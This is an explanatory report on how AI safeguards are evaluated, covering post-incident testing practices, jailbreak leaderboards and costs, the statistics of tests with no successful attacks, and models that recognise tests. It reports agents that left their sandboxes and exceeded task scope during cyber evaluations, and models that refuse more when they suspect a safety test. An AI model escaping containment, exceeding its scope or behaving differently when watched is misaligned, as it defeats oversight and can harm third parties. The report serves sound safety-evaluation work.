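After the July incidents, Anthropic asked every organisation that tests its pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards to follow a common set of practices. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) lists them:

- Run the agent in a hardened, isolated environment with no internet access by default, and check this before every evaluation. The only outside connection should be to the model itself.
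- Have the model try to escape beforehand, under close human supervision and without internet access.
- Confirm that the task can be solved, because agents with an impossible task often look for other routes.
- State what is in and out of scope as an instruction ("You should not access the internet"), not as a claim about the environment, which may turn out to be false.
- Monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic during the run, and end the run and alert a person if it goes out of scope.

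Each practice addresses something that went wrong. For example, in some of AISI's runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to treat the task as unsolvable within its scope. The prompt cannot fully explain why agents exceeded their scope, because they also did so in runs where they had the instructions they needed.

AISI is adding finer network controls and live monitoring, and will require a reason for allowing internet access. Blocking internet access makes a test safer but less realistic, because real attackers can look things up and download tools. Even a narrow connection can be risky, because OpenAI's models got out through the service that supplied their software. OpenAI's technical report on the incident lists stronger network protections, confined execution and better monitoring among its remedies.

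Testers can switch off the safeguard they want to study and leave other protections on. Anthropic's new monitor stops a model that tries to escape but doesn't have to block the hacking exercise. If the monitor ends a run, the log should mark the run as stopped, because counting it as a failure would make the model look less capable than it is.

Anthropic could look for past incidents because it had stored records of its runs, but its first search missed some runs that also had internet access. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a fourth break-in, from January 2026, that Anthropic found only in August. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged. The wider search found no other case as serious. Logging each run's actual network access and every outside connection would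 make such a search much easier and help testers discover whether a model solved a task or found the answer elsewhere.

### The UK principles and access to unprotected models

AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sets out five steps for developers who want to show that their safeguards prevent misuse.

1. State what the safeguards must prevent, which attackers they must stop and what the developer is assuming.
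2. Describe the safeguards. Some stop users from getting harmful behaviour out of the system, some keep dangerous users away from it, and others keep these protections working over time.
3. Collect evidence that the safeguards work, such as red teaming of single layers and of the whole system, or results on fixed sets of prompts. Outside experts should gather or review some of it.
4. Plan regular retests, because new jailbreaks appear after release.
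5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient, and share the reasoning for others to criticise.

A prompt suite supplies evidence for the third step and can be rerun for the fourth. Without the first step, nobody can judge whether an attack success rate of 2% is good enough. The steps come from *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, which is accompanied by a template for developers. AISI's follow-up, *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, provides an example safety case.

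The main weakness of the process is that developers write their own requirements and decide whether they have met them. A developer could set an easy target, so outside review matters. The principles also cover only misuse by people, not an agent that breaks into a real company during a test without being asked.

Few outsiders can test a leading commercial model without its safeguards. AISI can have the developers' filters turned off because it is a trusted testing partner, and it gets access to models under voluntary agreements with the companies, according to Country News. Specialist firms such as Irregular and some of Anthropic's early-access partners also receive versions with reduced safeguards. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it would review how it assesses requests for lowered safeguards or internet access, and what monitoring it expects from testers.

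Researchers without this access can still estimate capability with harmless questions of similar difficulty, as Zhu and colleagues did, though the model may do better or worse on harmful ones.

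## Public rankings of deployed models' safeguards

Outsiders who can't get an unprotected model can still send prompts to the finished product. Several organisations now do this on a large scale and publish rankings. Depending on the ranking, models are scored by refusal rate, attack success rate or a price in dollars. Some rankings compare complete products with models without filters.

### The Artificial Analysis Safety Index

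Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces a Safety Index covering 56 models. The company, which benchmarks AI models, combined four public evaluations with one of its own that tests whether models still refuse under common attacks. The harmful requests concern things almost everyone condemns, such as mass-casualty weapons. The index leaves out bias and privacy, where the right answer often depends on judgement or context.

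Each score is a weighted average of the share of harmful requests refused and the share of harmless requests answered, with more weight on refusals. This penalises over-refusal, but it also means a model can make up for weaker refusals by answering more harmless requests. The refusal rate, which the company also plots separately, is more useful to readers who care mainly about misuse.

Artificial Analysis tests proprietary models through their makers' own services and runs open-weight models locally without safety classifiers, to simulate how a motivated person could use each model. Someone who wants to misuse an open-weight model can avoid a hosting company's filters by downloading the model and running it themselves. People outside the developer normally can't do this with a proprietary model.

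The reasoning is sound, but the ranking mixes differences between models with differences between products. A proprietary model's score reflects both its refusal training and its maker's filters, while an open-weight model's score reflects only refusal training, so the proprietary model may score higher without being better trained. A business that rents an open-weight model from a host with good filters may also get a safer product than the score suggests. But an attacker who has the weights can retrain the model to stop refusing, so even the local test may make open-weight models look safer than they are.

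Artificial Analysis reports refusals by the service separately from refusals by the model, which helps show where the protection comes from. The separation is incomplete because, when the service blocks a request, the model's response to it remains unknown. Suppose a service blocks 60 of 100 harmful requests before they reach the model, and the model refuses 30 of the other 40. The product refuses 90%, but the model alone might refuse anywhere from 30% to 90%. An open-weight model that refuses 80% in the local test could therefore have better or worse refusal training than this model.

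### The cost of breaking a product

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, tested only closed models through their makers' interfaces, so its AI Security Leaderboard compares only products. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) looked for universal jailbreaks, defined as attacks that work on at least 75% of the requests in one dangerous field. They used 360 requests across five fields: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and hacking.

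The researchers broke known jailbreaks down into 67 building blocks. Software combined these at random into 1,000 attacks, and an experienced red teamer put together another 500. To save money, the researchers first tried each attack on eight requests per field. Attacks that worked on at least half moved on to 24 new requests, and those that again worked on at least half moved on to all 72 in the field.

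| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200, if one exists |

The costs of $58 and $278 are the amount spent on random attacks divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. For Grok, this implies total spending of about $3,700.

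Measuring an attacker's effort can reveal a universal jailbreak that an average success rate hides. A 5% success rate could mean that one attack in 20 works on every request, in which case an attacker who tries attacks at random would need about 20 tries on average to find one that does. It could also mean that every attack works on 5% of the requests, so no attack is universal.

Timm and colleagues also made a more detailed estimate for an attacker who needs only one universal jailbreak and stops after finding it. Roughly,

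cost = price per attempt × attempts per attack × attacks tried before one works

The imagined attacker tries each attack on eight requests, drops it if it works on fewer than four, and otherwise continues to 103 requests to confirm it is reliable. Suppose each attempt costs 2 cents, 10% of attacks pass the first check and one in 20 is universal. The attacker makes an average of 8 + 0.1 × 95 = 17.5 attempts per attack, or 350 attempts over 20 attacks, and spends $7. Without the first check, the same search would take 2,060 attempts and cost about $41. The full formula also raises the cost if the successful attacks are near-copies of one another, because ten versions of one trick are harder to find than ten different tricks.

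By this estimate, a universal jailbreak for Grok costs $102 to $206 in each field except biology, and one for Gemini costs $307 to $581. FAR.AI's launch statement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), instead uses the simple averages, by which both models "broke for under $300" and Grok's hacking safeguards broke for $24, compared with $206 in the detailed estimate. The models rank in the same order under all the assumptions the researchers tried, so the ranking is much more reliable than the dollar amounts.

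The amounts also assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools, so they leave out the labour of building them. They also leave out the risk that the provider closes the attacker's account. Because the amounts include the provider's prices, doubling the price of a model would make its safeguards look twice as strong.

A low cost doesn't show how useful the answers are, either. Timm and colleagues checked that answers were specific and relevant, but not that they were correct. A November 2026 proposal from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, would also cover usefulness. Ferreira (2026) reports in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* that the proposal grades a jailbreak by how much capability it gives the attacker, how widely it works and how easy it is to deploy.

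### What it means that two models held

Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol "held" in the sense that none of the 1,500 attacks was universal in any field, though some may still have worked on individual requests. The $14,200 is a statistical lower limit on the cost of finding a universal jailbreak by the same method, if one exists, and nobody has broken either model at that price.

Under FAR.AI's formula, testing twice as many attacks without finding a universal jailbreak would roughly double the limit, even if the safeguards hadn't changed. The headline claim that costs vary by more than a hundredfold therefore compares a measured cost with a limit set largely by the size of the test, and the true difference could be much larger. The limit is also the same for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so it can't show which is harder to break.

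A different kind of attack might cost much less. FAR.AI fixed its attacks in advance and left out methods that adapt to a model's replies, which Timm and colleagues say can be particularly effective against the best-defended models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* warns that a model without a known universal jailbreak "is not certified secure".

The automated judge's errors make the biology results especially uncertain. The launch statement says that $58 was enough for an attack that worked on Grok in every field, but Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak in biology for either Grok 4.5 or Gemini. Better biology safeguards could explain this, but so could the judge's errors. When people checked a sample of replies, they found that the judge had missed 20 of 60 successful biology attacks. At that rate, an attack that worked on every biology request would score about 67%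 on average, below the 75% needed to count as universal.

The judge's errors probably don't fully explain the biology results. Ten expert attacks passed the threshold in biology on the older Grok 4.3, and the judge may be less likely to miss the most detailed answers. The sample is small, so the true miss rate could plausibly be as low as 23%, in which case a perfect attack would usually pass. Still, the biology results are weak evidence that Grok 4.5 and Gemini resist universal jailbreaks in that field. The researchers could check by having people reread the replies to the attacks that came closest to passing.

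### Rankings from companies that sell testing

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* includes 78 model reports and 17 benchmarks. Two of the benchmarks measure the chance that a single jailbreak attempt gets past a model's safeguards against chemical or biological misuse. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, the success rates are 1.4% for chemical misuse and 2.9% for biological misuse. For Gemini 4 Neon, released the same month, they are 5.7% and 6.2%.

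A product that breaks on 2% of attempts could still pass FAR.AI's test, because it may have no universal jailbreak. The break rate per attempt matters more for an attacker who wants one answer, while the cost of a universal jailbreak matters more for an attacker who needs many answers.

Gray Swan's benchmarks also combine single messages with longer conversations, so two models with the same rate may have different weaknesses. Cisco, which also sells AI security, tested 15 closed models and found that they ranked differently on single-message attacks than on attacks over longer conversations.

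Participants in Gray Swan's public competitions don't know which model they are attacking. In the contest of 16 to 27 November 2026, the break rate per attempt ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Hiding the names should stop participants from choosing targets by reputation, but the models still didn't all face the same attacks.

Scale, a company that supplies data and testing to AI developers, ran a narrower test in September 2026. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) describes sending 1,849 human-written prompts to six models. The prompts covered eight kinds of hacking capability and 20 tactics for getting a model to cooperate. An automated judge counted a reply as a violation if it was meant for attack and specific enough to act on. One open-weight model had a violation rate of 44%. The rates for all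 closed frontier models were below 16%, and the two lowest rates were below 1%.

*New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that open-weight models also did worst in a tracker of how AI agents behave. The pattern seems real, but Scale's figures don't show how much of the gap comes from training. If Scale accessed the closed models through their makers' services, filters may explain some of the gap, as in the Artificial Analysis index.

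In Scale's red-team scoring, graders rate how harmful the request is before they read the reply, because a harmless reply can make the request look innocent. They then rate how much closer the reply brings the user to causing harm. For example, providing working code for a scanner that looks for weak points in a computer system is a medium-severity failure if the user asked to check their own code and a critical one if the user named a target. Oathout and colleagues also count the refusal of a legitimate request as a failure. The 44% figure combines violations of every severity, so it doesn't show how many were critical.

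Scale and Gray Swan both sell this kind of testing. They benefit if tests find problems, but they may also be reluctant to embarrass a client. Oathout and colleagues say that Scale does this work for frontier labs, among others. Gray Swan has an independence policy, but its tracker rates at least one system that carries the company's name, a version of Nemotron labelled "Gray Swan Cygnet". These interests make outside checks more valuable, though they don't show that the results are wrong. Gray Swan, like MLCommons, keeps its benchmark prompts private, which makes such checks harder.

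### Two results for DeepSeek-V4-Pro

The open-weight model DeepSeek-V4-Pro did very badly in one test and seemed to do well in another. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) reports that three attacks succeeded against it 98% to 100% of the time in every field tested. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, the same model had a negative resilience gap, meaning it gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than to plain requests.

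| | FAR.AI, May 2026 | MLCommons, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | Mass-casualty weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism | 264 seed prompts in 11 hazard categories |
| Plain requests | All blocked | Some unsafe responses |
| Attacks | Three, reported separately | Eleven, averaged |
| What the attacker controls | The user's message; in two attacks also the system prompt, and in one of these the start of the reply | The user's message only |
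| Access | DeepSeek's own service | Together AI, a hosting company |
| Judge | Not stated | Automated, with high published error rates |

The choice of attacks could account for the whole contrast, so both results could be correct for the same model. FAR.AI's most successful attack was a public jailbreak that people had already used on the previous DeepSeek model, and it worked on every request without any changes. MLCommons averaged results across 11 attacks from existing work, some several years old. If one of the 11 had worked every time and the other ten never, the average would have been 9.1%. A model that gave unsafe responses to 12% of plain requests would then have a negative gap, even though an attacker who knew the right attack could get an unsafe response to every request.

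Differences in what the attacker controls explain less. Two of FAR.AI's attacks used settings that MLCommons deliberately left out, but the public jailbreak required control of only the user's message.

The choice of requests also affects the gap. A negative gap, where the rate of unsafe responses is lower under attack, is possible only if the model gives some unsafe responses to plain requests or the judge wrongly flags some safe responses to them. The model blocked all of FAR.AI's plain requests, so attacks could only make the result worse. MLCommons' seed prompts included subjects such as sexual content and hate, and all of them had drawn unsafe responses from some models during screening.

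The judges may also have contributed to the difference. MLCommons' judge could have missed harmful replies in unusual formats, which would lower the rate under attack. FAR.AI doesn't say how it judged whether attacks succeeded, so its rates could include vague or incorrect answers. But Struppek and colleagues found that the model kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding while jailbroken. FAR.AI later used a jailbroken DeepSeek-V4-Pro to draft requests and sample answers for its leaderboard, which suggests that the replies were substantive.

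The two groups may have tested different versions. Fireworks AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro is Redefining Security Agent Economics* refers to a later release called DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813, so a model's name alone doesn't identify which version someone tested.

FAR.AI's result matters more for judging the risk of deliberate misuse, because an attacker needs only one method that works. It doesn't show how often a typical attack succeeds. The study reports no results for other models, so it also doesn't show that DeepSeek is weaker than they are. The MLCommons result doesn't show that the model is secure, or why it gave fewer unsafe responses under attack. Neither test shows whether the answers would help someone build a weapon, or what an attacker could do after downloading and altering the weights.

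Researchers could test these explanations by applying FAR.AI's public jailbreak to MLCommons' 264 seed prompts, running them on one dated version of the model, and having people check a sample of the replies. If nearly all the attacks succeeded, the choice of attacks would mainly explain the contrast. If most failed, the requests, the judge or the model version would be more likely to explain it.

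## What a test with no successful attacks proves

Suppose testers send 520 harmful prompts to an AI system and every attack fails. (AdvBench, a widely reused set of prompts written by a language model, has 520.) The result supports a narrower claim than "the system is safe."

### The rule of three

If each attack succeeds with probability p, the chance that all 520 fail is (1 − p)⁵²⁰. That chance is 0.5% if p is 1%, but 59% if p is 0.1%, so a test of a system on which one attack in a thousand succeeds would record no successful attacks more often than not.

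To find an upper limit on the rate, testers look for the value of p at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)⁵²⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/520) = 0.57%

If the true attack success rate were above 0.57%, a test like this would produce no successful attacks less than 5% of the time. This is what "95% confidence" means here. It doesn't mean there is a 95% probability that the true rate is below 0.57%, because that probability also depends on what was known about the system beforehand.

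For small rates, the limit simplifies to about 3/n for n attempts, because the natural logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p and the logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Here 3/520 gives 0.58%. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Drug companies use it to put a limit on the risk of a side effect that never appeared in their trials, and regulators require this, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*.

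A limit of 0.57% is one success in 174 attempts. If a million similar requests reached the product, a system at that limit would answer about 5,700 of them.

The rule assumes that the prompts are independent random draws from the population of requests the limit describes, that the judge catches every success, and that the system behaves the same outside the test. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends that readers of any report of zero events ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied, and for how long. In a prompt suite, the judge looks for the successes, and FAR.AI's judge missed 20 of 60 successful biology attacks. A judge with that miss rate would raise the limit from 0.57% to about 0.86%.

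AdvBench doesn't meet the first assumption, because nobody drew its prompts at random from what attackers send. The 0.57% therefore applies to a hypothetical set of similar prompts. The rule fits FAR.AI's leaderboard better, because software assembled its 1,000 random attacks from a defined set of building blocks. None of those attacks was universal against Fable 5, so at 95% confidence, universal jailbreaks make up less than about 0.3% of the attacks the software could produce.

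### How much a clean result should change a belief

An upper limit doesn't show how far a result should shift someone's opinion of a system. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates this with a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result if the system is risky divided by its probability if the system is safer. Multiplying the earlier odds that the system is risky by this ratio gives the new odds. A ratio of 1 changes nothing, and a ratio near 0 is strong evidence of safety. For n failed attacks and no successes, the ratio is

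Λ = [(1 − p_risky) / (1 − p_safer)]ⁿ

Suppose a developer says an update has halved the rate of successful attacks from 0.1% to 0.05%. The chance of seeing no successful attacks in 520 prompts is 59.4% at the old rate and 77.1% at the new one, a ratio of 0.77 between old and new. Someone who thought the two rates equally likely before the test would now put the probability of the old rate at 44% instead of 50%, so the result provides almost no evidence for the developer's claim. The ratio would still be 0.59 if the alternative to the old rate were a system that never failed.

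Larger rates are much easier to tell apart. The chance of seeing no successful attacks is 0.54% if the true success rate is 1% and 7.4% if it is 0.5%, a ratio of 0.073. If the two rates were equally likely before the test, this result would lower the probability of the 1% rate to about 7%.

A test with one successful attack gives a ratio about twice as high as a test with none, because the riskier system is twice as likely to produce that success. The table shows the odds after each result, starting from even odds.

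| Rates compared | No successful attacks in 520 | One successful attack in 520 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% and 0.5% | 13.7 to 1 for the lower rate | 6.8 to 1 for the lower rate |
| 0.5% and 0.25% | 3.7 to 1 for the lower rate | 1.8 to 1 for the lower rate |
| 0.27% and 0.13% | 2 to 1 for the lower rate | Even |
| 0.13% and 0.07% | 1.4 to 1 for the lower rate | 1.4 to 1 for the higher rate |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | 1.3 to 1 for the lower rate | 1.5 to 1 for the higher rate |
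| 0.01% and 0.005% | 1.03 to 1 for the lower rate | 1.9 to 1 for the higher rate |

A clean result and a single success are equally strong evidence, in opposite directions, when the risky rate is about 0.13%. If the safer rate is half the risky rate p, a clean result on n prompts gives a likelihood ratio Λ of roughly e^(−np/2), and a single success gives 2Λ. The two balance when Λ × 2Λ = 1, which gives p = ln 2 / n, or 0.133% for 520 prompts. The clean result is stronger evidence when p is above this value, and the single success is stronger when p is below it.

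Kaur uses the crossing point to argue against dismissing benchmarks, noting that at 1% a clean result carries 1.4 times as much evidence as one observed harm (measured by the logarithm of the ratio). This is correct, but it doesn't mean that a clean test could cancel out a failure that someone has already found. In the top row of the table, a clean result and a single harm are both evidence for the lower rate, because a system with a 1% rate would have produced about five successful attacks.

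No number of failed attacks can show that a system is unable to produce the forbidden behaviour, but one successful attack that testers can repeat shows that it can.

The strength of evidence needed depends on how bad a wrong decision would be. Suppose a regulator thinks that releasing an unsafe system is 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and starts from even odds. The regulator would then need a likelihood ratio of 0.01 or less. Kaur calculates that this takes 915 trials with no successful attacks to distinguish an attack success rate of 1% from 0.5%, but 92,097 to distinguish 0.01% from 0.005%. For very rare and catastrophic harms, larger prompt sets soon become impractical, and developers need other kinds of evidence.

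Comparing two systems by their attack success rates also takes more prompts than the 520 in AdvBench. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the success rate from 1% to 0.5%, testers need about 3,679 prompts for each system. With 520 prompts for each, the chance is 23%.

### Why a high success rate is not enough

Testers can get more evidence from fewer trials if they use a procedure that behaves very differently against safe and unsafe systems. Let q₁ be the chance that a procedure breaks an unsafe system and q₀ the chance that it breaks an acceptably safe one. If the procedure fails, the likelihood ratio is

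(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)

Kaur illustrates this with invented figures for a campaign by skilled attackers.

| Chance of breaking an unsafe system | Chance of breaking a safe system | Ratio after one failed campaign | Ratio after five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 0.11 | 0.00002 |
| 90% | 85% | 0.67 | 0.13 |
| 90% | 90% | 1 | 1 |

All three procedures succeed against unsafe systems 90% of the time, so an attack success rate measured only on those systems can't distinguish them. One failure of the first procedure is better evidence of safety than five failures of the second. Matching that one failure with fixed prompts would take about 4,400 trials without a successful attack, if the success rates being compared are 0.1% and 0.05%. A failure of the third provides no evidence, because it is equally likely against safe and unsafe systems.

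To estimate q₁, testers need a positive control, a system they already know is unsafe. They can use a helpful-only model to confirm that the judge recognises harmful answers. But that model answers plain requests anyway, so they can't use it to confirm that the attacks get past safeguards. An older product with a known weakness would be a better control for that. Estimating q₀ is harder because it requires a system that testers have good reason to think is safe.

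Testers also have to count each campaign as one trial. If an expert sends 100 messages, each based on the last reply, the messages aren't independent. A second trial means starting again, preferably with another person who doesn't know what the first one tried.

### Prompts that resemble each other

Fixed prompts can also be less independent than they look. AdvBench contains 24 requests for bomb-making instructions, and other prompts in it are repetitive too. In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) found that over 45% of its prompts were nearly identical to another prompt and over 11% were almost exact copies. At a looser similarity threshold, only about 11% of the prompts were unique, compared with nearly 94% in a sample of the same size from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

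If a model refuses one prompt, it will probably refuse a close copy, so the copy adds little information. Survey statisticians estimate the loss with the design effect. For groups of m similar prompts whose results have correlation ρ, the effective number of prompts is

n_eff = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

With groups of ten prompts and a correlation of only 0.1 between results in the same group, 520 prompts provide about as much information as 274 independent ones, and the rule of three gives an upper limit of roughly 1.1% on the attack success rate. With groups of 25 and the same correlation, they are equivalent to 153 independent prompts, and the limit is about 2%. These limits are approximate, and Kaur recommends a statistical model that represents the grouping directly.

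Sending each prompt several times raises the same problem. If testers collected five replies to each of the 520 prompts and all were harmless, they might apply the rule to 2,600 replies and report a limit of 0.12%. That limit would be right only if replies to the same prompt were independent. If the five replies always agreed, the limit would still be 0.57%.

Kaur found an unclear result in Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2. The company sampled five replies to each of 328 prompts and reported that four prompts produced at least one reply more harmful than a standard refusal. The card doesn't give the number of harmful replies among the 1,640, so readers can estimate how many prompts are risky but not how often a user would get a harmful reply.

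### Prompts that developers already know

AdvBench is public, so if a developer has trained a model on it, a test with no successful attacks shows only that the training worked on those 520 prompts.

Keeping prompts private, as MLCommons does, may not be enough if the model knows what such tests usually look like. *Models That Know How Evaluations Are Designed Score Safer* (2026) trained three families of models on synthetic documents describing seven typical features of evaluations, and the models then scored safer on safety benchmarks. Descriptions of real tests are common online, so ordinary training data could plausibly have a similar effect.

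Testers can check for memorised prompts by writing new ones with the same goals and comparing the results. If attacks succeed much more often with the new prompts, the clean result on the old ones was misleading.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may also refuse because it recognises that it is being tested. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models transcripts from tests and from real use and asked which were which. They measured the chance that a model would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. The models scored from 0.76 to 0.89, where guessing would score 0.5. Among the closed models, each developer's newest did best. Gemini 3.1 Pro labelled at least 90% of the StrongREJECT transcripts as tests, whichever of its selected questions the researchers asked.

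The models answered a direct question, so these scores don't show whether they think about testing unprompted or whether doing so changes their behavior. In *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, Zhuang and Aranguri (2026) examined the reasoning that Qwen3-32B, an open model, wrote before answering harmful requests. The model refused 34.7% of the time when its reasoning mentioned no suspicion of a test, 42.6% when it suspected a test of its abilities, and 79.8% when it suspected a test of its safety.

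The difference is large, but the researchers had picked the 55 prompts that made the model most suspicious, and more blatant prompts could cause both suspicion and refusal. Weighting each prompt equally narrows the gap to 38.8% versus 73.6%. The researchers also inserted suspicious sentences into the model's reasoning to test whether suspicion causes refusal, but the paper is inconsistent about which kind of sentence increased refusals.

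A different experiment suggests that a model's written suspicion of being tested affects its refusals less than its internal activity does. Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, found 5,000 neurons (small computing units) in the open model QwQ-32B whose activity changed when the model wrote about being tested. Holding these neurons at their usual level almost stopped such remarks and also made the model refuse less, even in runs where it would have made no remark. The remarks accounted for only 4% to 10% of the fall in refusals, while about half came from the neurons' direct contribution to refusal.

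Recognition and refusal therefore seem to overlap inside this model. Testers who suppress recognition may weaken refusal directly, which could make the model look less safe than it is in real use. Discarding transcripts that mention a test won't solve the problem either. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) studied six open models whose internal activity distinguished test prompts from real ones, yet at least 93.9% of each model's replies gave no sign of it. The paper also describes the evidence on how suspicion affects behaviour as mixed. One earlier study found that open models behaved much the same when they said they suspected a test, while another found that Kimi K2.5 refused more often because of it.

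A clean result can be much weaker evidence if the model recognises that it is being tested. Suppose a model recognises 90% of the 520 prompts as a test and refuses them all for that reason. Only the other 52 show how it normally behaves, and they give an upper limit of about 5.6% on the attack success rate. If it recognises all 520, the result sets no upper limit on the success rate in real use.

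More realistic prompts may make tests harder for models to recognise. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) compared 37 open models and found that their ability to detect tests depended mostly on the benchmark's format. Developers could also check samples of real conversations, where there is no test to recognise.

### Attackers who adapt

The rule of three assumes that the next prompt comes from the same source as the tested ones, but a real attacker who sees 520 prompts fail will try something else. Defences that researchers reported as strong have later failed against attackers who adapted to them. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) explains that claims of strength are fragile because a paper on a defence typically reports that the defence withstood every attack tried, and one new attack can overturn that conclusion.

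New attacks raised the success rate in NIST's agent tests from 11% to 81%. A larger sample of the old attack would have measured the 11% more precisely but would not have revealed the higher rate. Anthropic's automated classifier test likewise missed the universal jailbreak that people later found.

A test in which no fixed prompt succeeds is still useful for checking that an update hasn't reopened an old weakness. To learn about new attacks, a developer needs people or software that can respond to the system's replies. The developer should also report how long these testers tried and what access they had.

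### When failed attacks go unpublished

Research on attacks has the opposite bias. Researchers can publish a surprising weakness more easily than an attack that didn't work, so published success rates may make systems look easier to break than they are.

Suppose researchers try 20 attack methods on 50 prompts each, and every method has a true success rate of 10%. Each should succeed about five times, but there is a 70% chance that at least one will succeed nine or more times by luck. If the researchers publish only the best method, readers will probably see a rate of 18% or higher. If the researchers tested that method again on new prompts, its measured rate would usually fall back towards 10%.

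Leaving out failed methods matters even when the reported success isn't due to luck. If 19 methods never work and one works on 10% of prompts, the published 10% is accurate. But readers won't know that an attacker who picked one of the 20 at random would succeed on only 0.5% of prompts on average, or how much searching it took to find the one that works.

Developers can badly mislead readers in the other direction by reporting only a test set with no successful attacks, along with its 95% limit. If the true success rate is 0.57%, each new set of 520 prompts has a 5% chance of producing no successful attacks, so a developer who runs 20 sets has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of getting at least one such result.

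It isn't clear how often either kind of selection happens. *Adaptive and AI-Augmented Security Testing* (2026), a survey of software security research, acknowledges a bias towards positive results but gives no rate. *Does p-Hacking Mitigate or Exacerbate the Effects of Publication Bias?* (2026) shows mathematically that favouring results in one direction biases published estimates, but it can't show how common this is in jailbreak research. Kaur's preliminary review of nine public documents from AI developers found only one result with exact counts of both harmful outcomes and trials. The missing counts make selection hard to detect, but they aren't evidence that the developers hid anything.

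Selective reporting can also make an attack look weaker than it is. Many attacks have adjustable settings, and *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) points out that settings left out of a paper may work on prompts where the reported one fails. An attacker who tries every setting could achieve more goals than the best single rate suggests. Reporting the results for every setting would reveal both problems.

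### Registering tests in advance

Medical researchers often register a trial before it starts, so they can't quietly change what counts as success. Kaur proposes that AI developers do the same by recording the harms they will test, the rate they want to be able to detect, how they will choose prompts and what result would change their decision. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* suggests timestamped submissions, which would let testers register prompts without making them public.

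Researchers can search freely for new attacks before they register a test. For example, they could try 20 methods, then register the most promising one and test it on prompts they haven't used. They should still publish the results of the other 19.

Repeating published work is another check. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) turned descriptions of jailbreaks into working code and ran them all under the same test conditions. This can show that a published success rate was too high, but it can't recover attacks that nobody published. A register of planned tests would at least let outsiders ask about results that never appeared.

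## A worked design for a prompt suite

Suppose a company is about to launch a general assistant that accepts text and images. The model has refusal training, an input filter checks each request, and an output filter checks each reply before the user sees it. The company wants to know how much protection the two filters add and whether they block harmless requests. The assistant and its results are imaginary, but the arithmetic would be the same for a real product.

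### The claim and the success criteria

The company first writes down the claim it wants to test. On the first attempt, the filters should lower the success rate of role-play attacks by at least 20 percentage points and add at most 5 points to the refusal rate for plainly worded harmless requests. The company has decided that a smaller reduction wouldn't justify the cost of running the filters. Role-play is the main attack because MLCommons found the highest rates of unsafe responses in that category. The company will also report results for the other attacks, but won't use them to decide whether the claim holds.

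Many testers skip this step. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) reviewed six red-teaming exercises and 104 research papers and found that the purpose was often vague. *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, advises testers to decide why they are testing, and then exactly what they are measuring, before they choose any tests.

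An attack succeeds if the text that reaches the user gives specific help with the seed's harmful goal. The judge follows the StrongREJECT instructions, and a score above 0.5 counts as a success. The company decides in advance how to handle some awkward cases. If the output filter cuts a reply off halfway, the half the user saw still counts. The judge decodes a reply in cipher before scoring it. An attack fails if the reply answers some other question.

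Two people then apply these criteria separately to 50 replies from a pilot run. If they often disagree, the company rewrites the criteria, since an automated judge is unlikely to do better with instructions that confuse people.

### Seeds and their harmless counterparts

The writers draft 300 harmful seeds in ten hazard categories and keep the best 20 in each. Two reviewers check that every seed breaks a specific clause of the company's usage policy, contains no attack and isn't a near-copy of another seed. They also check that a helpful-only version of the model can answer each seed, so a high success rate for plain seeds on that version will confirm that the selection worked, but not how capable the model is in general.

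Reviewers mark the seeds that reasonable people might disagree about, so the company can check whether its result still holds without them. Feffer and colleagues call disputed risks "dissentive" and give hate speech as an example, because it has many definitions. They call risks "consentive" if they consider them unacceptable in any context, such as leaking private information. Of the 104 papers they surveyed, 69 dealt only with dissentive risks.

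Each harmful seed gets a harmless counterpart on the same subject, with similar length and wording. For example, the counterpart to a question about how to get into somebody else's account is a question about how to recover one's own. Another reviewer, who hasn't seen the harmful seeds, confirms that an assistant should answer each counterpart.

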